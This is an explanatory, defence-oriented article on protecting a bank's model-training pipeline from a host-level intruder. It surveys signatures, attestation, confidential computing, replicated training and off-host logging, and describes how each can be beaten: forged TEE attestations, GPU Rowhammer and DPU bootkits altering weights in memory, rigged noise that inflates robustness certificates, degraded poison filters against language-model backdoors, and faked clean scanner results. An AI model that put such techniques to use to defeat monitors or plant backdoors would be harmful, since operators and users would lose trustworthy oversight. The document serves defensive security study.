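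Even a scanner that an attacker can beat may change what the attacker does. An attacker who doesn't want to risk leaving a backdoor in the model file can falsify the scores instead, but that takes a running program, which the bank could find.

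## The case for placing trust outside the host

A scanner can find signs of a backdoor in a finished model, but it can't establish how the model was made. Engineers who would place trust outside the host want evidence of that history that an administrator on the training server can't forge. The bank's guarantee that its model came from correct labels and unaltered code now depends on the operating system of every machine in the pipeline. These engineers want it to depend instead on a few secret keys, protections built into the processor, and a small checking machine that the intruder has never reached.

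### Signatures on data and labels

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from any input. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Hashes alone offer little protection if the attacker can rewrite both the files and the list of hashes. A digital signature is harder to replace, because the attacker would need the signer's private key to make a new one.

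Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example together with its label. For a record $x$ with label $y$, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(x,y)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $sk$ the private key. Before training, a program recomputes $H(x,y)$ from the stored data and checks it against $\sigma$. The check fails if anyone has changed the payment or its label since the bank signed them. Signing the two together also stops an attacker from swapping valid labels between payments. The check doesn't look for statistical patterns, so it would catch 30 gift card purchases relabelled in the data lake, which a poison filter would miss.

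According to Raff and colleagues, an attacker would then have to alter data before anyone labels it, or get hired as a labeller and enter false labels without attracting attention. Either method affects only new data, so the defender can go back to an earlier version. Having several people label each item makes the second method harder.

In the bank's pipeline, an intruder on the case-handling server could enter a false label before the server signs it, and the signature would be valid. Keeping the private key in a separate signing device would stop the intruder from copying the key, but the intruder could still send the device false labels to sign.

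Signing each pair separately also leaves the dataset as a whole unprotected. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 gift card purchases were fraudulent. If an attacker deletes 40 of the fraudulent ones, every remaining signature is still valid, but only 80 of the remaining 160 purchases are fraudulent. The estimated probability of fraud falls to 50%, and the bank stops blocking these purchases because it blocks only payments above 50%.

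An attacker can also bring back old records. Suppose the bank signs a record labeling each payment honest when it arrives, then signs a new version labeling it fraud after a successful dispute. An intruder who restores the first version changes the label back without forging a signature.

| Change | Do signatures on each pair expose it? |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a stored payment or label | Yes |
| Swapping labels between payments | Yes |
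| Entering a false label before signing | No |
| Deleting or duplicating signed records | No |
| Restoring an older signed version | No |
| Changing the order of training | No |
| Changing the working copy after the check | No |

The bank could detect when records have been deleted or replaced with old versions by signing a dated list of all current records each week and keeping it on another machine. An intruder on the training server is harder to stop, because they can wait until the records pass the signature check and then change the labels in memory, as the *(A)iSpy* add-on does.

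### Signed records of a training run

Signatures on the data also can't show what the training job did with that data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that automatically records this in an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, software and settings that went into a model. Developers usually write these lists by hand, and buyers have to trust that they are accurate.

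On the platform, a developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface that accepts no custom code. A worker machine trains the model inside a container, an isolated software environment, and records the software and settings it used. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, signs the list of hashes, and issues a signed bill of materials. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm that a model file came from a particular run on particular data. If the bank's scoring servers accepted only models with such a record, an intruder could no longer edit the weights in the registry undetected.

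Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job in tests on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. That was 2.9% of the total time for the shortest job (under 14 seconds) and less than 0.2% for the longest (almost four minutes). The tests varied only the number of passes through the data, so they don't show how long the platform would need to hash a year of payments.

The platform protects buyers from a dishonest developer, but buyers and developers both have to trust the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who escapes from the container or gains higher privileges could still compromise the training. An administrator on the bank's training server already has those privileges, and could alter the loss calculation while still obtaining a valid record of the result. An attacker who stole the signing key could forge the record outright. The platform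 also doesn't check whether data are trustworthy, so it accepts poisoned data if the format is valid.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the keys in dedicated hardware, adding hashes of the platform's own code to the record, and later running the workers inside hardware isolation. They left out hardware isolation at first because of its cost, its dependence on particular chips and its history of security flaws. Instead, they had to restrict developers to approved classification and regression jobs in TensorFlow, a common machine learning framework, so a team that writes its own training code couldn't use the prototype.

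### Measured boot and attestation

To trust a signed record, the bank needs to know what software the signing machine was running. Measured boot keeps a record of this, usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the main processor. The TPM has registers that software can add to but can't set to a chosen value. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which updates a register $r$:

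$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the next program's code and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The firmware measures the boot loader, which measures the kernel, and so on. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that starts later can't erase the evidence of an altered boot loader. Measured boot only keeps a record, while a separate feature, Secure Boot, blocks software without an approved signature from starting.

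Attestation sends this record to another machine. The bank's checking machine sends the training server a fresh random number. The TPM signs the number together with its register values, and the checking machine compares those values with a list of expected ones. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing a signed answer saved before the break-in. Each software update changes the expected values, so the bank has to keep the list current or the checking machine will reject the bank's own servers.

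The registers record the state of software when it loaded. They don't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in an approved kernel. They also wouldn't show that a correctly signed program was tampering with data as it ran.

AICert, one of the earlier systems that Vandendriessche and colleagues review, uses a TPM to tie the training settings, hashes of the data and the finished weights to the software that started the machine. They say it gives only a coarse view of what happens during training.

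### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program while it runs, even from the host's administrator. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) explains that trusted and untrusted programs share the same processor, unlike with a TPM. According to *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026), the environment should keep its code and data secret and unaltered even if an attacker fully controls the operating system.

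Early versions protected small pieces of a program. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page explains that newer ones from Intel, AMD and Nvidia aim to protect entire virtual machines or graphics cards. The bank could use them for its weekly training as follows:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The host's hypervisor can still pause or stop the virtual machine, but sees only encrypted data if it reads the memory.
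2. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing the hash.
3. The graphics card produces its own signed report, and the virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the card.
4. A key server elsewhere in the bank checks both reports. If they match the approved software and hardware, it releases the key that decrypts the training data.

If an intruder has altered the training program in the virtual machine's starting image, the hash will be wrong and the key server won't release the key. If the server does release the key, the training program should check the data's signatures inside the protected machine, where the host can't change the labels after the check.

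Running the training job in a virtual machine isolated from the host removes the host's operating system from the trusted computing base, but the processor, its firmware and the graphics card still have to work correctly, as does everything inside the virtual machine, including a second operating system. An intruder who steals the password of an engineer with access to the virtual machine bypasses the isolation. The host can also stop the job or supply an old copy of the encrypted data, and the training program has to detect the old copy itself.

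The slowdown depends heavily on how much data moves between the main processor and the graphics card, because the system has to encrypt the data on one side and decrypt them on the other. A large model that stays in the card's memory and computes for a long time on each batch should slow down relatively little. The bank's classifier is small and reads millions of records, so encryption could take up a larger share of its running time. But its total training time is short, so the bank may be able to accept a percentage slowdown that would add a lot of time to training a large language model.

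The technology is already on sale. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first confidential graphics card, the H100, dates to 2023, and Google announced a cloud service for clusters of these cards in May 2025.

### Repeating the training

The bank could also train the model again on independent hardware and compare the results. This requires no special processor, and it can expose tampering with the training code, the runtime or the weights without anyone having to find a trigger. Both runs need the same starting weights, settings, data and batch order. If both runs read the same table of false labels, they will produce the same wrong model.

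In practice, two honest runs often give slightly different weights because computers round numbers. A common 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, so it rounds the number to 16,777,216. As a result,

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0, \qquad (16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1.$$

A graphics card divides a long sum among thousands of processing units, and the order in which it adds their results can vary from run to run. Different chips and software versions also divide the work differently. These variations can cause tiny differences in the results, which can grow over thousands of training steps. Two runs of the same training job can therefore produce model files with different hashes even though nobody has tampered with either file.

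Engineers can often get identical results by using the same model of chip, the same software and slower methods that fix the order in which numbers are added. But two identical machines may share a security flaw that would let an intruder into both.

Comparing individual steps limits how far rounding differences can grow. The training server saves the weights as it goes and sends hashes of them to the checking machine before it learns which steps the checking machine will examine. The checking machine then picks some steps, obtains the weights from the start of each one, repeats the calculation and accepts small differences. If the attacker interfered with a share $q$ of the steps and the bank checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of missing all the tampered ones is about

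$$(1-q)^k.$$

Checking 150 steps misses tampering about 5% of the time if the attacker altered 2% of steps, but 86% of the time if the attacker altered only 0.1%. The bank could improve its chances by also checking the steps in which the weights changed most. These figures assume that each tampered step exceeds the tolerance, but an attacker might stay within it by spreading a small change over many steps.

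The bank's classifier is small enough to train twice in full. But if the bank has a second machine it trusts more than the first, it could just deploy the model trained there. Repeating the training is more useful when the bank doesn't fully trust either machine, or when a model is so large that the bank can only check a sample of the steps.

A proof of training would let the bank check a run without repeating all of it. In one approach, called proof of learning, the training server records intermediate weights and the data used to get from one set to the next, and a verifier repeats selected parts of the run. As with any check that allows a tolerance, a dishonest server may be able to construct a false record in which every part falls within the tolerance.

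A cryptographic proof does not need the tolerance. The server turns each calculation into a mathematical statement and produces a short proof that it followed the agreed procedure on data with a particular hash. The proof is fast to check and requires no trust in the server's hardware, but producing it takes far more computation than the training itself. This makes the method much more realistic for a small classifier than for a large language model. The proof would also show only that the server trained on the stated data, whose labels could still be false.

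### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the attestation on which confidential computing relies. It came weeks after two other attacks on trusted execution environments (The Hacker News, 2025). In their summary, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe fitting a device called an interposer between a server's memory and its socket to record the encrypted data passing through. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

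The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. If $m$ is the data, $a$ its address in memory and $K$ the key, the processor stores

$$c = E_K(a, m).$$

The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value, so Chuang and colleagues could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They worked out a signing program's secret key by watching which entries it read from a table. On Intel machines, one such key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. With that key, they could sign a report for any software, including software running with no protection. They extracted the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date.

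They also ran work on an unprotected graphics card and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting another computer's report as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the host.

The attack requires physical access and control of the machine's operating system. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope and expect customers to use a data centre they trust. A trusted data centre doesn't fully protect the bank, because an attacker can physically attack a different machine. An attacker could buy a server with the right processor, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign a false report on a bank server they control over the network. If the bank's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, it will release the training data to an unprotected machine.

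Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places, or confirming that a machine is in a trusted data centre. A bank that owns its servers can limit reports to particular processors fairly easily, since it knows which ones it bought. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that an older version of Intel's technology for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write, but that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. On servers, protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues.

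Other attacks on these environments have needed no physical access. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, as the first to defeat their integrity protection using software alone. It also lists a flaw, disclosed by Google in February 2025, that let attackers load malicious microcode (the processor's low-level instructions) on AMD machines. A remote intruder with administrator access might be able to use such attacks, so the bank also has to reject reports from processors with outdated firmware.

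### Bit flips in the graphics card

Rowhammer attacks change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row until a bit flips. In 2025, researchers used this on an Nvidia graphics card to damage a model's weights. Two Rowhammer attacks from 2026 let an ordinary user take over the host.

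In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of 17 Nvidia RTX A6000 cards from the Ampere generation and on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. Their attack targets page tables, the lists a card uses to translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. By flipping the right bit, they gained control of one of these lists and pointed it at the computer's main memory, which they could then read and rewrite. This took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, once they had found a suitable bit on the card. They averaged 4.65 flips an hour on the vulnerable cards, and about 9% of the flips they observed were usable, so finding a suitable bit would take a little over two hours at those rates.

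The attacker needs permission to run ordinary programs on the machine, but not an administrator account. Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs small errors, has to be off, as it is by default on these cards. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the attack works only if the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is also off. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, is commonly off by default.

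*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed this last condition. The attack used flipped bits to take control of an RTX A6000's memory, then altered messages that the card sends to its driver, the program that operates the card from inside the kernel. The driver trusted those messages, and bugs in how it handled them gave the attackers administrator control even with the IOMMU on. The attack also needs error correction to be off and a feature for sharing memory between processor and card to be on.

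Researchers cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library while it was in the graphics card's memory. The attack left the weights and the library's file on disk unchanged, so neither a signed training record nor a measurement taken at start-up would have revealed it. Anyone checking the models' accuracy would have noticed immediately, but an attacker with the same control of the card's memory could try a subtler change.

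Nvidia advised Hu and colleagues to turn on error correction. Lin and colleagues reported that this reduces the card's usable memory by 6.25% and its speed by up to 10%, and found two cloud providers that left it off by default. They also warned that error correction can fail when several bits flip at once, as attacks on ordinary computer memory had shown. In August 2026, the security firm Security Arsenal reported in *GPUThor Rowhammer Attack Bypasses NVIDIA ECC Memory Protection* that a new attack had bypassed error correction on Nvidia cards.

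It is uncertain how far this threatens confidential computing. Lin and colleagues list the effect of their attack on a card in confidential mode as unknown. Most server-class cards also use a different type of memory, and when Lin and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a graphics card with that memory. For now, these two papers are much stronger evidence of a risk to shared workstation cards than to the servers a bank would use for confidential training.

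### Controllers and data processing units

A server's smaller computers can also undermine the host's protections. Nvidia's security researchers found 18 flaws in widely used firmware for one of these, the baseboard management controller, and wrote working attacks for nine of them. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the researchers used a controller to rewrite settings in the chip that stores the host's firmware and turn off Secure Boot. Attestation might still reveal the changed setting. But if an attacker can also replace the first program that takes measurements, the replacement can send false hashes to the TPM, so the processor has to verify that first program by other means.

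Many AI data centres use data processing units (DPUs), cards with their own processors and operating systems that take over networking and security work from the host. In principle, a DPU is a good place for security checks because an intruder on the host doesn't automatically control it. NVIDIA sells monitoring software that runs on its BlueField DPUs and examines the host's memory for signs of attack. That requires access to the memory, which would be equally useful to an attacker who took over the card.

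A data processing unit (DPU) can itself be compromised and used to attack its host. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael bypassed Secure Boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 and installed what they describe as the first known DPU bootkit, a malicious program that loads before the operating system. They then attacked the host through direct memory access, which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor. Separately, Cyber Security News reported that in July 2026 Nvidia disclosed a BlueField-3 flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could let a malicious user of a virtual machine run code on affected systems.

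In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on AI models running on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, the researchers changed a model's weights remotely and greatly increased its estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, an altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. A signature on the stored model would have remained valid, because the researchers changed the copy in memory.

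The attacker generally needs network access to a DPU or a baseboard management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. Nvidia replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, which supports Nvidia's point that the method isn't new.

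Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. The bank could include these settings in its attestation policy, so that the key server does not release data to a host that starts with memory protection turned off. The bank would also have to attest the DPU's firmware, since the host processor's report does not cover software running on the card.

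## Can a defence be trusted on a compromised machine?

The three views differ first on how far to trust a defence when an intruder controls the machine it runs on. Many ordinary security tools, such as antivirus agents and log collectors, run on the machines they protect. A company may also run its data filters and accuracy tests on the same servers as the rest of the pipeline. Engineers who place trust outside the host give little weight to reports from any of these tools. The bank's chance of noticing that an intruder had changed a defence depends on whether the defence visibly stops working or keeps reporting success.

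### False certificates of robustness

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and certifies a radius within which no change to the input can alter that answer. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) made the certified radius incorrect by tampering with the noise, without changing the model, the input or the certification program.

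In their experiments, the program first classified 100 noisy copies of a picture to find the most common class. It then classified 10,000 more, counted the votes for that class, and computed a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true share of votes, with a 0.1% chance of setting the bound too high. It gave all the remaining votes to a single rival class, which simplifies the radius to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

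Dahiya and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.25. Noise that makes the model agree with itself more often produces a larger radius.

The noise comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value into a sequence of numbers that look random. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers, and NumPy turns each one into a value from the Gaussian bell curve. Eight of the bits determine the slice of the curve, one determines the sign, and the other 55 determine the position within the slice. One attack changed the sign bit so that negative values became positive. Another changed the eight slice bits to push values towards zero, which made the noisy copies look more like the original picture.

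Each attack was tested at several strengths on 500 images from CIFAR-10, and the table shows the strongest and weakest versions. The last column gives results for one of NIST's randomness tests on 1,000 samples of a million bits each. A good generator should pass on at least 980 of them.

| Tampering | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images with a radius more than 1.5 times too large | Passes out of 1,000 |
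|---|---|---|---|
| All negative noise made positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Some negative noise made positive | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| All noise pushed towards zero | 41 times | 26% | 0 |
| Some noise pushed towards zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 |

The factor of 81 is less serious than it sounds, because the model had almost no certified robustness on that image. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.9993$, which gives a radius of 0.80, so an honest radius 81 times smaller can't be more than 0.01. The 28% is more worrying. In earlier tests on ImageNet, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius 17% of the time, and within twice the radius 53% of the time.

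Dahiya and colleagues also write that a defender who only monitors accuracy couldn't detect these attacks. That is doubtful for the strongest attack, which produces the same noise as a cruder experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500, a drop that a defender with labelled test images could notice.

### Why the randomness tests missed it

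NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for the random number generators used in cryptography. Three of these tests detected every version of the attack on samples of a million bits. The claim in the paper's abstract that the tests fail to detect the attack is true of short samples.

One of the three, the frequency test, compares the number of ones with the number of zeros. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for it, and a sample of 100 bits contains only one or two sign bits. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the length matters. Suppose the attacker makes a share $\varphi$ of the negative values positive. In a sample of $n$ bits, this shifts the difference between ones and zeros by $\varphi n/64$ on average, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about $\sqrt{n}$. The shift relative to chance is

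$$z=\frac{\varphi n/64}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{\varphi\sqrt{n}}{64}.$$

A sample fails when the difference exceeds about 2.6 times $\sqrt{n}$. For the strongest attack, $\varphi=1$, so $z$ is 0.16 at 100 bits and 15.6 at a million. The weaker sign attack passed 299 times in 1,000, which fits a $\varphi$ of about one fifth. Its pass rate dropped noticeably only on samples longer than 100,000 bits.

Testing the finished noise takes less data. Dahiya and colleagues used a standard test to check whether 5,000 noise values followed a bell curve, and it detected three of the four attacks in the table. It missed the weakest, which overstated the radius by at most a factor of six. They recommend adding several such tests to the official standards, because no single test detected every attack reliably. The NIST suite already takes hours to run, so a company couldn't apply it continuously. A failed test doesn't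 prove tampering, since Python's default generator failed most of the NIST tests even when it hadn't been tampered with.

Dahiya and colleagues assumed an attacker who could tamper only with the random number generator. An administrator on the host could also make the generator return properly random numbers whenever a test program calls it, or leave the noise alone and overwrite the radius. More thorough tests on the same machine would not help against either attack.

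### Filters, reference sets and detectors

Banerjee and Aarne describe two attacks on data filters. In an algorithm swap, an attacker replaces the filter with a less accurate one. In algorithm degradation, the attacker interferes while the company is developing the filter, for instance by poisoning the examples it learns from. Comparing the filter with a trusted fingerprint would expose a swap but not degradation, because the company built and approved the degraded filter itself.

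A small loss of accuracy can help the attacker a great deal. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 malicious documents can backdoor a language model. At 1,150 tokens (words or parts of words) each, that comes to 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes a share $t$ of the poison, the attacker has to submit

$$N=\frac{287{,}500}{1-t}$$

tokens for enough of them to get through. A filter that catches 99.9% forces the attacker to submit about 287 million tokens, and one that catches 99% only 29 million. The attacker's job is ten times easier, yet the filter still removes nearly all the poison and would look healthy to anyone watching it. Banerjee and Aarne apply these figures to a model with five trillion parameters, while the experiments behind them stopped at 13 billion. The totals are therefore speculative, but the tenfold difference doesn't depend on the size of the model.

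Many filters and backdoor detectors compare suspect data with a clean reference set. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that many defences assumed access to such a set, and argues that it must be very pure. Newer methods often make the same assumption. The defence in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) needs only a small clean set, such as ten examples per class, and *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned data starting from verified examples. A small set is easier to check by hand and to store on another machine. But if the bank leaves it on the compromised host, an intruder has fewer examples to change.

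In the earlier gift card example, the training data mark 45% of the purchases as fraud after the attack. Suppose the bank's reference set contains 20 similar purchases, 12 of them fraudulent. That 60% fraud rate should make the bank suspicious of the training data. But if the attacker relabels just three of the 12 as legitimate, the reference set also shows 45%, and the comparison makes the false labels look correct.

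Some researchers try to do without a trusted set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to separate a clean subset from the poisoned data. Defences that normally require clean data succeeded 35 times with this subset, and 23 times with a guaranteed clean set one-twentieth the size of the training data. The method is useful to a company that collects data from strangers. On a compromised host, however, it depends on the program that chooses the subset and the stored copy of CLIP, and anyone with administrator access can change both.

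An intruder can also corrupt a detector that learns what normal activity looks like. Suppose the bank's training server sends out 10 gigabytes a night, and the detector raises an alarm if a night's traffic exceeds the average of the previous 30 nights by more than 30%. Stealing another 10 gigabytes in one night would set off the alarm. An intruder who raises the traffic by 1% a night would double it in 70 nights and never be more than about 16% above the average, because the stolen data would raise the average too. An intruder with write access to the stored traffic records could raise the past figures immediately.

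Evaluation results are simpler to falsify. An intruder on the bank's evaluation server could write a better score into the registry or lower the score that a new model needs for approval. If the model is bad, the false score may soon be exposed, because disputed payments will eventually show how much fraud the model missed. A backdoored model usually has good accuracy, so its maker has more reason to falsify the result of the backdoor scan, and ordinary payments would never reveal that change.

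### Security agents

An endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent watches a machine for signs of attack and reports to a central console. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, often disable the agent first. The security firm ESET tracks almost 90 tools that criminals use for this. Of these, 54 exploit flaws in legitimate drivers, 15 are free programs such as rootkit removers that attackers misuse, and seven are simple scripts. A smaller but growing group of tools freezes the agent or blocks its messages to the console without shutting it down, so it would still appear in a list of running programs.

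Changing to another product offers limited protection. MS-ISAC (2026), which shares threat information among US state and local governments, warned that a tool used by the ransomware group Qilin targets more than 300 security products from nearly every major vendor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reported the security company Halcyon's finding that leading ransomware groups now disable agents as standard practice. These sources show that the practice is widespread among ransomware groups, but they don't show how common it is across all break-ins. Ransomware groups also need to disable the agent only briefly, because they soon announce themselves. An intruder who wants to alter a model quietly might avoid silencing the agent, since a server that stops reporting can raise an alarm.

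False reports avoid that problem. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. In April 2026 it split the category "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which covers hiding from a defence, and "Defense Impairment", which covers damaging it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An intruder can do both, and MITRE describes attackers who turn off Windows' built-in antivirus and then display a fake window that shows the machine as protected. It recommends checking whether the security services are running and comparing the result with the displayed status. That works against a fake window, but an attacker in the kernel can falsify both the displayed status and the result of the check.

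Records of an intrusion are often missing too. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research arm, found inadequate logging or visibility in 42% of the incidents it handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18% in the previous quarter. In some incidents, intruders had deleted logs that existed only on the affected machine. In others, the logs covered only a few hours or had been overwritten by newer entries.

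It is less clear how often attackers are to blame for missing logs. Sophos (2023), another security company, studied cases from January 2022 to mid-2023 and found logs missing in nearly 42% of them. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases. Sophos' newer study of 661 cases, *Nowhere, man* (2026), found that the main reason for missing logs was that they were unavailable, and that problems with how long companies kept logs had doubled. Some firewalls kept only 24 hours of logs by default. A bank that finds a gap in its logs therefore can't assume that an intruder made it.

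### Missing defences and corrupted ones

A bank that knows it has no backdoor scanner can take other precautions, such as retraining its model after a break-in. It may skip those precautions if it has a scanner that always reports that the model is clean.

Ivanti supplies an integrity checker for Connect Secure, an appliance that lets employees reach a company's network from outside. The checker looks for unexpected changes to the appliance's files. In February 2024, CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* reported that the checker had found no mismatches on appliances where investigators then discovered web shells, programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Intruders had overwritten files and changed timestamps to make the appliances look clean. CISA warned that the scans could create "a false sense of security".

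CISA also showed in a laboratory that an intruder could keep access through a factory reset and evade the checker. Ivanti replied that it knew of no attacker who had kept access after customers installed its security updates. That reply addresses the laboratory finding, but not the real investigations in which the checker failed to detect a compromise.

Attackers targeted the checker again in a campaign that began in December 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Ivanti Connect Secure zero-day exploited since mid-December (CVE-2025-0282)* (2025), they changed the list of expected files that the appliance's internal checker uses for comparison, much as an attacker might poison a reference set. Other malware from the campaign displayed a fake progress bar while it blocked the real upgrade, according to the security firm Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget. Administrators would have believed they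 had updated the appliance.

Mandiant (2025) reports that Ivanti and its customers still discovered this campaign because of the checker's results. These are network appliances, not machine learning servers, but the case is good evidence that an alarm deserves more weight than a clean result from the same tool. An intruder has a clear reason to fake a clean result and usually much less reason to fake an alarm. Fake alarms can still help an attacker, however. Dahiya and colleagues note that an attacker who makes certified radii too small can waste a victim's computing time or make the victim doubt sound predictions.

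The earlier example of a backdoor scanner shows how much a clean result is worth. The scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and after a break-in the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at one in two. A clean result from an honest scanner lowers that chance to 10%. Now let $c$ be the chance that an intruder who planted a backdoor also made the scanner pass every model. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor is

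$$\frac{c+0.1(1-c)}{c+0.1(1-c)+0.9}.$$

The chance of a backdoor is about 24% if $c$ is 20%, and about 38% if $c$ is 50%. If the intruder certainly controls the scanner, the chance is about 53%, so the result gives the bank no reassurance. A bank that trusts the result anyway would still put the chance at 10%.

### Planted samples

Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, which means giving a filter known malicious samples and checking whether it catches them. With 100 samples, a filter whose detection rate has fallen from 99.9% to 99% would still catch every one about 37% of the time. With 1,000, a healthy filter misses one on average and the degraded filter misses ten. If a company investigates whenever more than three get through, it will detect the degraded filter about 99% of the time and raise a false alarm about a healthy one about 2% of the time.

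These figures assume that the filter treats the planted samples like any other poison. An intruder who can read the list of planted samples can corrupt the filter so that it catches only those. An intruder can also make the filter ignore one kind of poison without changing its general accuracy, and the test would reveal this only if the planted samples included that kind. The bank should therefore use another machine to create new samples for each test and count the results. It also has to remove any planted samples that the filter misses before they reach the training job.

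The same approach works for certification. A linear model separates its classes with a flat boundary, so the correct radius is the distance from the input to that boundary, which the bank can calculate without noise. The bank could occasionally ask the host to certify such a model. A radius well above the true distance would suggest a problem with the noise or the program, although an intruder who recognised the test could return the correct radius.

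### Logs on another machine

Cisco Talos recommends keeping logs for at least 90 days and sending them to a separate system as they are created, so that they survive tampering or a rebuild of the host. The log server should let other machines add records but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the training server then cannot erase the record of how the break-in began.

The protection is weaker for later events, because the intruder now controls what the training server sends. Logs from other machines can help. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and change that a company applies to its data. If the bank's preparation job reports that it removed 50 records, the data lake should have sent 50 more records than the feature store received. An intruder on one server would have to make a false report match both counts. Changing labels without removing records would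 pass this test, so the machines also need to log fingerprints of the data they send and receive.

The log server also needs administrator accounts that don't work on the rest of the pipeline, and somebody has to investigate when a machine stops sending logs.

### Approval by several people

Requiring several people to approve a change makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen password, to cause damage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changing datasets and filters and for putting a new model into service. They also want someone to verify independently that the model in service is the one that was approved. They warn elsewhere that senior executives can often override security controls.

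On a compromised host, the weak point is the information the approvers receive. Three people who read the same false test result will probably all approve the model, and adding a fourth wouldn't help. An administrator may also be able to skip the approval step if the program that enforces it runs on the same server. The bank could instead have each approver sign the model's fingerprint on a separate device and have the scoring servers reject any model without enough signatures. This would stop an intruder from replacing the model in the registry after approval, but not from submitting a backdoored model for approval.

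### Repeating the check elsewhere

Repeating the work on a second machine can expose false certificates as well as tampered training. The second machine would generate its own noise and count the votes again. With 10,000 noisy copies, chance alone would rarely make the two vote shares differ by more than about two percentage points. A bigger difference would be reason to investigate, whether the intruder changed the noise, the program or the reported radius.

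As with training steps, the bank could repeat a random sample of certificates, chosen after the host has reported its results. The weaker of the two sign attacks inflated the radius by more than 1.5 times on 9% of images. If each of those produced a noticeable difference in votes, a sample of 50 certificates would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. An attacker who falsifies only one important certificate would probably escape detection, so the bank should always repeat the certificates on which it has the most to lose.

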